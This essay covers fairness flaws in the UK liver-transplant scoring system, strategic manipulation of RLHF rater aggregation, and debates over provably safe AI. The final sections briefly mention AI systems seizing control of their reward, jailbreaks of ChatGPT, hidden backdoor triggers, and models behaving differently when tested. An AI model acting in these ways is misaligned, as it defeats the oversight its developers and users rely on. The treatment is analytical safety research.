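Suppose that one liver suits two patients. Leah is 28 and would live 3 years without a transplant and 30 with one. Martin is 64 and would live 1 year without a transplant and 12 with one. The liver would give Leah 27 more years and Martin 11. Their scores depend on how many years the calculation counts:

| Years counted | Leah's gain | Martin's gain | First in line |
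|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 | Martin |
| 10 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Martin |
| 15 | 15 − 3 = 12 | 12 − 1 = 11 | Leah |
| All | 30 − 3 = 27 | 12 − 1 = 11 | Leah |

With a five-year limit, both patients get the maximum score for survival after a transplant, so their order depends only on how long they would survive without one. Leah ranks lower because she can survive longer on the waiting list. Extending the limit to ten years would not help her, since the order changes only when the limit exceeds 14 years.

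The Edinburgh figures show the same pattern. The two age groups' scores differ by 611 days, but their predicted survival after a transplant differs by only 26 days, so nearly all of the gap comes from the waiting-list model. Narayanan and colleagues point out that about 85 per cent of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the post-transplant model predicts about 4.5 years for most people and hardly affects the ranking.

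Gains from transplantation extend well past the scheme's five-year limit. In *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation*, patients with moderately severe disease had a life expectancy of 11.1 years with a transplant and 4.5 years without one. The designers chose the limit because they had little data on longer survival. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned them that the limit would underestimate how much younger people gain.

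Offering Martin the first liver could still be the right decision. Unlike Martin, Leah can wait three years, so both survive if another suitable liver arrives in time. But patients like Martin keep joining the list, and Leah may not reach the top until she is almost as ill as they are. The score gives each day on the waiting list the same weight as a healthy day, although patients who waited for years told the charities about lost careers and, in one case, a plan for suicide.

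The waiting-list predictions are also uncertain. Most patients get a transplant or leave the list within two years, so few records show how long someone would survive without a transplant. If centres quickly gave livers to the young patients most at risk, the data don't include the deaths those transplants prevented, and the model would underestimate young patients' risk of dying without a transplant.

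### Patients with cancer

Contrary to clinical judgement, the first version of the score predicted that cancer would help patients with chronic liver disease survive without a transplant, which lowered their chance of an offer. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) added tumours to simulated patients with chronic liver disease. A small tumour typically doubled predicted survival without a transplant, and a large one multiplied it by about 1.5.

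Narayanan and colleagues trace the problem to the use of separate waiting-list models for people with and without cancer. The two groups also differ in liver function. The NHS's reference patient without cancer has a bilirubin level of 62, a sign of a failing liver, while the one with cancer has a level of 22. Because the cancer model is fitted mostly to people whose livers still work fairly well, its predictions can be far too optimistic for someone who has both cancer and a failing liver.

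During the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score. They were 58 per cent more likely to die or become too ill for a transplant while waiting than patients with chronic liver disease alone.

NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the models in response. Its statisticians simulated 14 versions of the score on the 559 donors and 1,194 patients of 2018/19, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) gives the results. Four of them show what was at stake:

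| Version | Died or removed | Livers offered first to a cancer patient | Predicted years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme then in use | 49 | 5% | 4,086 |
| Most years of life | 51 | 3% | 4,131 |
| Fewest deaths | 42 | 23% | 3,725 |
| Recommended version | 48 | 15% | 3,886 |

The working group ruled out versions that put people with cancer first for less than 10 per cent of livers or for more than 21 per cent, their share of the list. This excluded both the version with the fewest deaths and the one with the most years of life. The group could not settle from the data how to weigh these aims against each other, so it had to make a value judgement.

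The simulations were also too inaccurate to choose between the versions. In the simulation of the scheme then in use, 49 patients died or left the list because they had deteriorated, but the actual number was 61. That error of 12 is larger than the difference in deaths between any two versions.

The registry recorded so few deaths after the second year that the statisticians replaced its basic waiting-list survival curves with curves built from published studies. The NHS adopted new estimates in October 2022. In 2025 the charities were still asking whether the change had worked for people with cancer.

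The re-estimation did not help younger patients. In the recommended version, people aged 17 to 49 got 24 per cent of the livers, compared with 28 per cent in reality, although they made up 31 per cent of the list. People aged 60 or over got 45 per cent instead of 38. The statisticians reported this shift, explaining that cancer patients tend to be older, and the working group still recommended this version.

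### Properties to test before use

The NHS judged the score by total deaths and years of life, which did not reveal that a tumour could improve a patient's predicted survival. Its designers could have written down some properties that any acceptable score should have, and checked them before 2018:

- A new tumour or a worse blood result never raises a patient's predicted survival without a transplant.
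- A patient of any age can reach a score that brings an offer before she becomes too ill for surgery.
- A patient who is too well to join the list never outscores one with highly urgent disease.
- Two patients keep their order when the horizon changes from five years to ten or twenty.

The first version of the score failed the first property, and the Edinburgh results suggest that the score fails the third. A score can fail the last property for good reasons, so failing it is only a warning. Still, the designers would have learned from such a failure that the choice of five years mattered.

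A more obvious property is that a patient who grows sicker never loses priority if nothing changes for anyone else. A score based on benefit can violate this. Suppose an infection cuts a patient's expected survival without a transplant from 1 year to 6 months, and her expected survival with one from 4.5 years to 3.5. Her score, the number of years she would gain from a transplant, falls from 3.5 to 3. Whether she should lose priority is an ethical question, which the designers would have had to answer if they had written the property down.

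Checking the tumour property does not require a powerful solver of the kind used on neural auctions. In a standard survival regression, the predicted chance of being alive at time $t$ is

$$S(t)=S_0(t)^{\exp(\beta\cdot x)}$$

where $S_0$ is the curve for a reference patient, $x$ lists how the patient differs from that reference, and $\beta$ gives the weights. If the weight on bilirubin is positive, a higher level lowers predicted survival for every possible patient. One plus sign is the whole proof.

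Comparing the models with and without cancer takes one more step. Let $S_n$ and $S_c$ be their reference curves, and let $h_n$ and $h_c$ be the weighted sums they give the same patient without and with a tumour. The tumour does not improve her predicted survival at time $t$ if and only if

$$h_c-h_n\;\ge\;\ln\frac{\ln S_n(t)}{\ln S_c(t)}$$

The right-hand side is the same for everyone. If the models have no terms that combine two characteristics, the left-hand side is a sum with one term per characteristic, so a program can find the worst case by picking the worst value of each separately. It can repeat this for every day of the five years in well under a second. If the check fails, the program also gives an example of a patient for whom cancer counts as an advantage.

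People can test a score without its formulas by trying examples. The NHS repeatedly told Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, that she would not understand the score. She later learned how it treated younger people from an online calculator that an Edinburgh surgeon had built.

### The simpler American score

The United States ranks most liver patients with MELD, a score of how likely they are to die soon without a transplant. The original version uses three blood tests:

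$$\text{MELD}=3.78\ln(\text{bilirubin})+11.2\ln(\text{INR})+9.57\ln(\text{creatinine})+6.43$$

INR measures how slowly blood clots, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. All three weights are positive, so a worse result can never lower a patient's priority. Like the British models, MELD came from fitting a regression to patients' records, but in MELD's case anyone can prove this property by checking the signs of the weights.

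Adding detail can destroy such a property. MELD 3.0, a newer American version, includes sodium, which falls as liver disease gets worse. Its sodium terms are

$$(137-\text{sodium})\times\big(0.82-0.24\ln(\text{bilirubin})\big)$$

The second bracket turns negative once bilirubin passes about 30 mg/dL, roughly thirty times the normal level. A patient with a bilirubin of 40 mg/dL whose sodium drops from 137 to 125 loses about 0.8 points despite becoming sicker. The fault is small and affects few people, and anyone can find it because the formula is public.

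MELD does not use age, and in the Edinburgh data it gave younger and older patients the same median score. It also ignores the risk of death after a transplant, as *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* notes. The blood tests it relies on do not measure the danger from a tumour, so American officials have had to set the priority of cancer patients separately. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* found that transplants extended the lives of Americans with liver cancer, but that patients without cancer would probably have gained more from the same livers.

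How well a simple score works also depends on the patients it was fitted to. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that UKELD, derived from British patients, predicted their survival better than MELD did. But researchers using American records from 2006 to 2009 estimated that UKELD would save significantly fewer lives than MELD.

### The case against predictive allocation

Narayanan and colleagues use the liver score to illustrate a broader argument. Their paper *Against Predictive Optimization* argues that decisions about people based on predictions of their future share flaws that better engineering rarely removes, and that institutions should often reject systems that make decisions this way.

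One of these flaws is a mismatch between what a model predicts and what its users care about. The NHS wanted to maximise years of life but predicted survival only up to five years, because it had data on that. Another is that people cannot easily contest a prediction. Meredith found that her doctors knew little about the score, could not override it and had no way to appeal.

Narayanan and colleagues also object that prediction makes one ethical view the default. A program can add up years of life, but no committee wants to decide how many points a patient should lose for drinking. Some patients think it unfair that people born with liver disease wait behind people whose disease came from alcohol. Narayanan and colleagues want the ethical view to be chosen by public debate rather than by ease of calculation, though they do not insist that these patients are right.

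They object less to the liver score than to crime prediction because someone has to choose between patients within hours, health is more predictable than criminal behaviour, and they accept that the new system saved more lives than the old one. They suggest collecting better data or constraining the age distribution of recipients, and prefer either option to removing age from the models.

The main reply to their general argument is that a simpler rule also causes deaths, though nobody can identify the people who die because of it. *Survival Benefit‐Based Deceased‐Donor Liver Allocation* simulated a score much like the British one for the United States, also with a five-year horizon, and estimated that it would save more than 2,000 years of life annually compared with MELD. The British experience is a reason to discount that figure, which comes from a model's predictions. But even a much smaller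 gain would be a strong argument against returning to a simpler score only because it is easier to explain.

Removing the five-year limit would not end the dispute over age either. If the score counted whole lifetimes accurately, Leah would come before Martin, and many people in their sixties would die waiting behind patients who could have waited longer. The tumour error was a mistake by anyone's standards, and a routine check could have caught it, but no amount of data will settle how to weigh Martin's one remaining year against Leah's lost decades. Using UKELD or MELD also involves a choice about this, because both scores ignore how long anyone lives after a transplant.

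### The redesign

In 2025 a committee reviewed the British scheme. PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease that often begins in their twenties or thirties, welcomed most of the draft recommendations in its response, *NLOS* (2025). The draft proposed a score based on need, with more clinical information than UKELD and possibly measures of quality of life. The score would no longer use unadjusted age. Patients with certain diagnoses would get extra points, and everyone would have access to a public calculator and a right of appeal.

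A score based on need would drop the prediction of survival after a transplant, which was the original reason for the reform. If Narayanan and colleagues are right that this prediction hardly affects the ranking, little would be lost. The result would depend much more on how well the new score measures need, since the waiting-list model caused both the tumour error and most of the age gap.

Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* in December that the review was complete and that Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, a co-author of the paper that exposed the tumour error, would lead its implementation. The allocation policy that took effect two months earlier still ranked patients by the Transplant Benefit Score. PSC Support warned that the NHS had not yet made some changes to the scheme that its advisers had agreed more than five years before, and asked for computer systems that staff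 can update quickly.

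## Training language models on many people's ratings

A liver or a place in a canton goes to one patient or one family. When a company trains a language model on people's ratings, everyone gets the same model, including the raters who wanted it to behave differently. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF:

1. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and a rater picks the better one.
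2. A program fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score. If two answers score $r$ and $r'$, it predicts that a rater will prefer the first with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r-r')})$. A lead of one point means 73 per cent.
3. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

RLHF is a mechanism in which the ratings are the reports and the outcome is a policy, meaning how the model responds to every prompt. Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that RLHF treats disagreement between raters as random error around one shared opinion. If raters want different things, fitting the reward model also determines whose preferences count.

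### Reward learning as a Borda count

In a Borda count, voters rank the candidates, and a candidate gets a point each time a voter ranks it above another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard reward learning ranks answers as a Borda count would.

The proof is short. Write $B(y)$ for the share of comparisons that answer $y$ wins against a randomly chosen candidate, counting a comparison with itself as a tie. At the best fit, the share the reward model predicts must equal the actual share, since otherwise the program could improve the fit by moving that answer's score. With $m$ candidates, this means

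$$B(y)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{z}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}$$

The right-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score.

The theorem assumes unlimited ratings, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models also have to score answers that nobody has rated. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) studies more restricted models and which properties of good voting rules they can satisfy.

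Suppose five raters compare four answers. Three of them rank the answers A, B, C, D, and two rank them B, A, C, D.

| Answer | Wins, honest ratings (of 15) | Wins, one false ranking (of 15) | Wins, with a copy of B added (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 11 | 16 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 17 |
| Copy of B | – | – | 12 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If everyone is honest, A gets the highest score. But one of the two raters who prefer B can make B win by claiming that A is worse than C and D, without changing what she says about B.

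The last column shows a problem that can arise even when every rater is honest. Adding a paraphrase of B, which every rater ranks just below B, gives B extra wins and puts it ahead of A. Halpern and colleagues expect this to happen with language models, because a model often produces many versions of the same answer.

They also report that many developers replace the raters' individual choices with the majority's choice on each pair before fitting the reward model. This turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many other answers they beat by majority. The false ranking above would then fail, because A would still beat every other answer. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also applies to the Copeland rule, so other false rankings can succeed.

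A Borda count also does not measure how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 20 per cent of students need this information and each gains 10 from it, while each of the others loses 1 in wasted time. Mentioning the grant gives an average benefit of 1.2 per student, but 80 per cent of ratings go against it, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has.

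They also tested what happens when ratings mix two aims. In one public dataset, half of the ratings judged which answer was more helpful and half judged which was less harmful. A reward model fitted to all the ratings scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, compared with 4 per cent for a model fitted only to the ratings of harm. When they had the first model estimate a range of scores for each answer and used the low end, the figure fell from 25 to 13 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 68 to 66 per cent.

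### Why the median resists exaggeration

Suppose five raters say how much detail a model should give about drug doses, on a scale from 1 to 10. They want 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. If the company uses the mean, the result is 5. The rater who wants 6 can report 10, which moves the mean to 5.8, much closer to 6.

If the company uses the median, the result is also 5, but she cannot move it closer to the 6 she wants. Any report of 5 or more leaves the median unchanged, and a lower report moves it further from 6. Raters who want less than the median cannot improve the result either, by the same argument in reverse, and a rater at the median already gets the result she wants.

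This argument requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each rater has a favourite number and likes the result less the further it moves from that number in either direction. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that the median is strategyproof under this condition. He also showed that, among rules that use only people's favourite numbers, treat everyone alike and are Pareto-efficient, the strategyproof ones are exactly those that take the median of the reports and some fixed numbers chosen in advance. For example, adding four 1s to the five reports would always select the lowest report, which might suit a cautious company.

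The condition can easily fail. The rater who wants 9 may think vague advice about doses is worse than a refusal. If she reports 1, the median falls from 5 to 3, which she prefers.

### Raters who care about several qualities

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who care about several qualities of an answer. Each rater puts a weight on every quality, and an answer's value to her is the weighted sum. A program estimates each rater's weights from her comparisons and picks the policy with the highest total value.

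In their example, the first rater cares only about one quality and the second only about another. Call these brevity and warmth.

| Answer | Brevity | Warmth | Value to rater 1 | Value to rater 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Curt | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

The program should choose the balanced answer. But if the first rater labels her comparisons as if she disliked warmth as much as she likes brevity, the program treats the balanced answer as worth nothing to her. Its apparent total falls to 0.50, so the program chooses the curt answer. The first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.50.

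In the worst case, one dishonest rater can destroy almost all of the group's welfare by claiming to care strongly about a quality that no rater values but that her preferred answer has in abundance. In the example that proves this, the other raters care so little that their combined weights equal the most that one rater can claim. The same lie would fail against a large group with strong views.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that preventing such lies can greatly reduce the total value that raters get from the chosen answer. Suppose each of five raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to her, and all five share a second choice, worth almost 1 to each. Every other answer is worth almost nothing. Choosing the shared second choice gives a total of almost 5. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method without lotteries must either follow one rater or only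 ever choose between two answers at most. If it follows one rater, the total is about 1. If it can choose only two answers, both may be ones that nobody wants. With $k$ raters, any strategyproof method, even one that uses lotteries, may achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible total. The loss can be much smaller when raters mostly agree.

Their own method avoids this bound by restricting the problem, as Moulin's theorem does:

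1. Estimate each rater's weights from her own comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each quality, take the median of the raters' weights.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

The restriction is that the model can vary each quality independently. The best policy then pushes each quality as far as possible in the direction given by the sign of the median weight. This is in effect a majority vote among the raters on each quality, so exaggerating a weight does not change the result.

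Real answers rarely allow this, because more warmth usually takes more words. For example, three raters might compare the earlier balanced and curt answers, with weights on brevity and warmth of (3, 1), (2, 3) and (10, 3). The median weights are 3 and 3, so the balanced answer wins by 3 to 2.25. The first rater slightly prefers the curt answer, which scores 2.25 under her true weights, against 2 for the balanced one. If she claims a weight of 10 on brevity, the median weight on brevity rises to 10 and the curt answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5.

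Even when the qualities are independent, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can flip the sign of a median. With $d$ qualities and $n$ comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The bound on lost welfare is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{d/k}+k\sqrt{d/n}$$

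The first term shrinks as more raters join, but the second grows unless each of them also labels more comparisons. The first term also depends on the median weight approaching the average weight as the group grows. This happens if opinions are spread symmetrically, but not in the grant example, where the median is −1 and the average is 1.2 no matter how many students take part.

These results show that raters can gain by lying, but not how often they try to. A contractor who supplies a tiny share of the labels has little to gain, but a group that organises its members to rate a public chatbot could have much more influence.

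### Voting on each choice

In August 2026, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues showed in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* how to do without independent qualities. They treat a model's work as a long series of choices between two answers. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to a choice between two options, and a majority vote on each choice is strategyproof because a rater's welfare is the sum over all the choices. They proved that, whatever the results of these votes, a single model can match their effect on every rater's welfare as closely as desired.

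Unlike Kleine Buening and colleagues, they assume that the program learns each rater's reported preferences without error. Both papers assume that an answer's value is a weighted sum of known features.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also apply the menu argument from auctions, with model behaviours on each rater's menu instead of items and prices. Because the raters share one model, the same behaviour must be the favourite on every rater's menu. This is much harder to arrange than in an auction, where bidders can get different items.

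One rule that achieves it is random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random and follows her preferences. A single model can imitate this on average by giving each answer about as often as raters prefer it. Here is what different rules would do about the grant:

| Rule | Chats that mention the grant | Average benefit per student | Can students gain by exaggerating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, median or Borda count | 0% | 0 | No |
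| Random dictatorship | 20% | 0.24 | No |
| Highest average benefit | 100% | 1.2 | Yes |

With only two options, a Borda count is a majority vote, so lying does not help. The rule with the highest average benefit requires information about how much students care, and wealthier students could exaggerate how much hearing about the grant bothers them.

Ordinary RLHF already works like a random dictatorship if raters always pick the answer they prefer, all of them label the same mix of questions that users later ask, and the model gives answers at the frequencies the reward model predicts. Training usually goes further and pushes the model towards the top-scoring answer, which is why raters can gain by lying under the Borda count.

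### The case for guaranteed safe AI

A training method can give raters no reason to lie and still produce a model that behaves badly. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of dangerous systems should prove that those systems behave acceptably.

A program that maximises a score does whatever scores well, whether or not its designers intended it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a system rewarded for human approval might do best by taking control of the reward. Other researchers have observed milder forms of this in existing systems.

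**Tests miss some of these gaps.** OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safety measures within a day. Someone could also plant a hidden trigger that is practically impossible to find unless you already know it. A safety test, like a search for profitable bids in a neural auction, can find failures but cannot prove that there are none. Tests also assume that future cases will resemble past ones, and a capable system might recognise a test and behave differently.

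A proof that covers every case needs a world model that predicts the effects of the system's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the actions against both. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that a system trained to satisfy a proof checker has less opportunity to cheat than one trained to pass tests, because its program must be correct in all cases.

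There is strong evidence for the first two premises, but the third is true only relative to the world model. According to a formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each of $n$ steps, a proven property holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Over 1,000 steps, that lower bound is only 37 per cent if $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, but 99.9 per cent if it is one in a million.

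### Whether the provable property is the one that matters

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many for verification tools. Dalrymple and colleagues can answer this objection because their verifier can check each output before it takes effect, without analysing the network.

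His objection to the world model is harder to answer. He argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. His example is a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove a sequence is safe for humans before making it. Biologists do not know what much of human RNA does, so nobody could write the model that such a proof needs. A machine could provably refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens, which Dalrymple and colleagues suggest as an early application, but that proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

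Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they may still be false.

The specification raises a similar problem, because proving that a system meets a specification does not correct flaws in the specification. Halpern and colleagues argue that nobody can fully specify good behaviour for a language model, because people's judgements depend on tacit knowledge and subtle trade-offs. People recognise a good answer more easily than they can define one, so developers turned to ratings. Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this. They write that "harm" has disputed edge cases, and that an easily measured substitute for it may stop tracking real harm once a powerful system optimises for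 it.

They reply that a safety specification only has to rule out unacceptable results and can be fully satisfied, so there is less pressure to exploit it than a score that can always go higher. They add that other approaches to safety also need a formal objective, and that AI systems could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them disagree.

These replies are convincing for narrow properties, such as a car's distance from pedestrians, but weaker for a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. A developer could learn a specification of that rule from ratings, but a proof would then show only that the chatbot conforms to the learned specification, including any effects of the voting rule implicit in it.

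In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) proved that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human ability.

Such a conflict can arise when a program asks the system whether the program itself will ever stop. If the system answers yes, the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops. Either a yes or a no would be false, so a safe system must decline to answer, and the program then stops. A person who trusts the system can work out that the program stops, but the system cannot give that answer. The result rules out perfection under strict definitions, but it does not rule out proofs of narrower properties of useful systems.

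### The British programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a planned £18 million competition to develop specialised AI for its Safeguarded AI programme, because general models were improving faster than it had expected. It put the money into verification tools instead. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 version of the programme's plan, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that events have disproved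 its earlier hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

These changes move the programme towards problems where the objections are weakest, though they do not show that the technical idea was wrong. In secure software, people can often prove a property close to the one they want, such as the absence of certain faults. An earlier American programme built verified software components that withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to write verified software, but he expects machine learning to remain better at some tasks, so its risks will still need other safeguards. He and Dalrymple's group recommend working on several approaches at once.

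Ammann writes that as AI does more of the proving, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check. Her plan lists as an open problem how the people affected should decide which risks and trade-offs a specification allows. If five agencies each name the highest failure rate they would accept for a power grid and the median is chosen, none of them can gain by exaggerating, as long as each prefers rates closer to its own. If they must also trade that rate off against cost and speed, an agency may gain by exaggerating its priorities.
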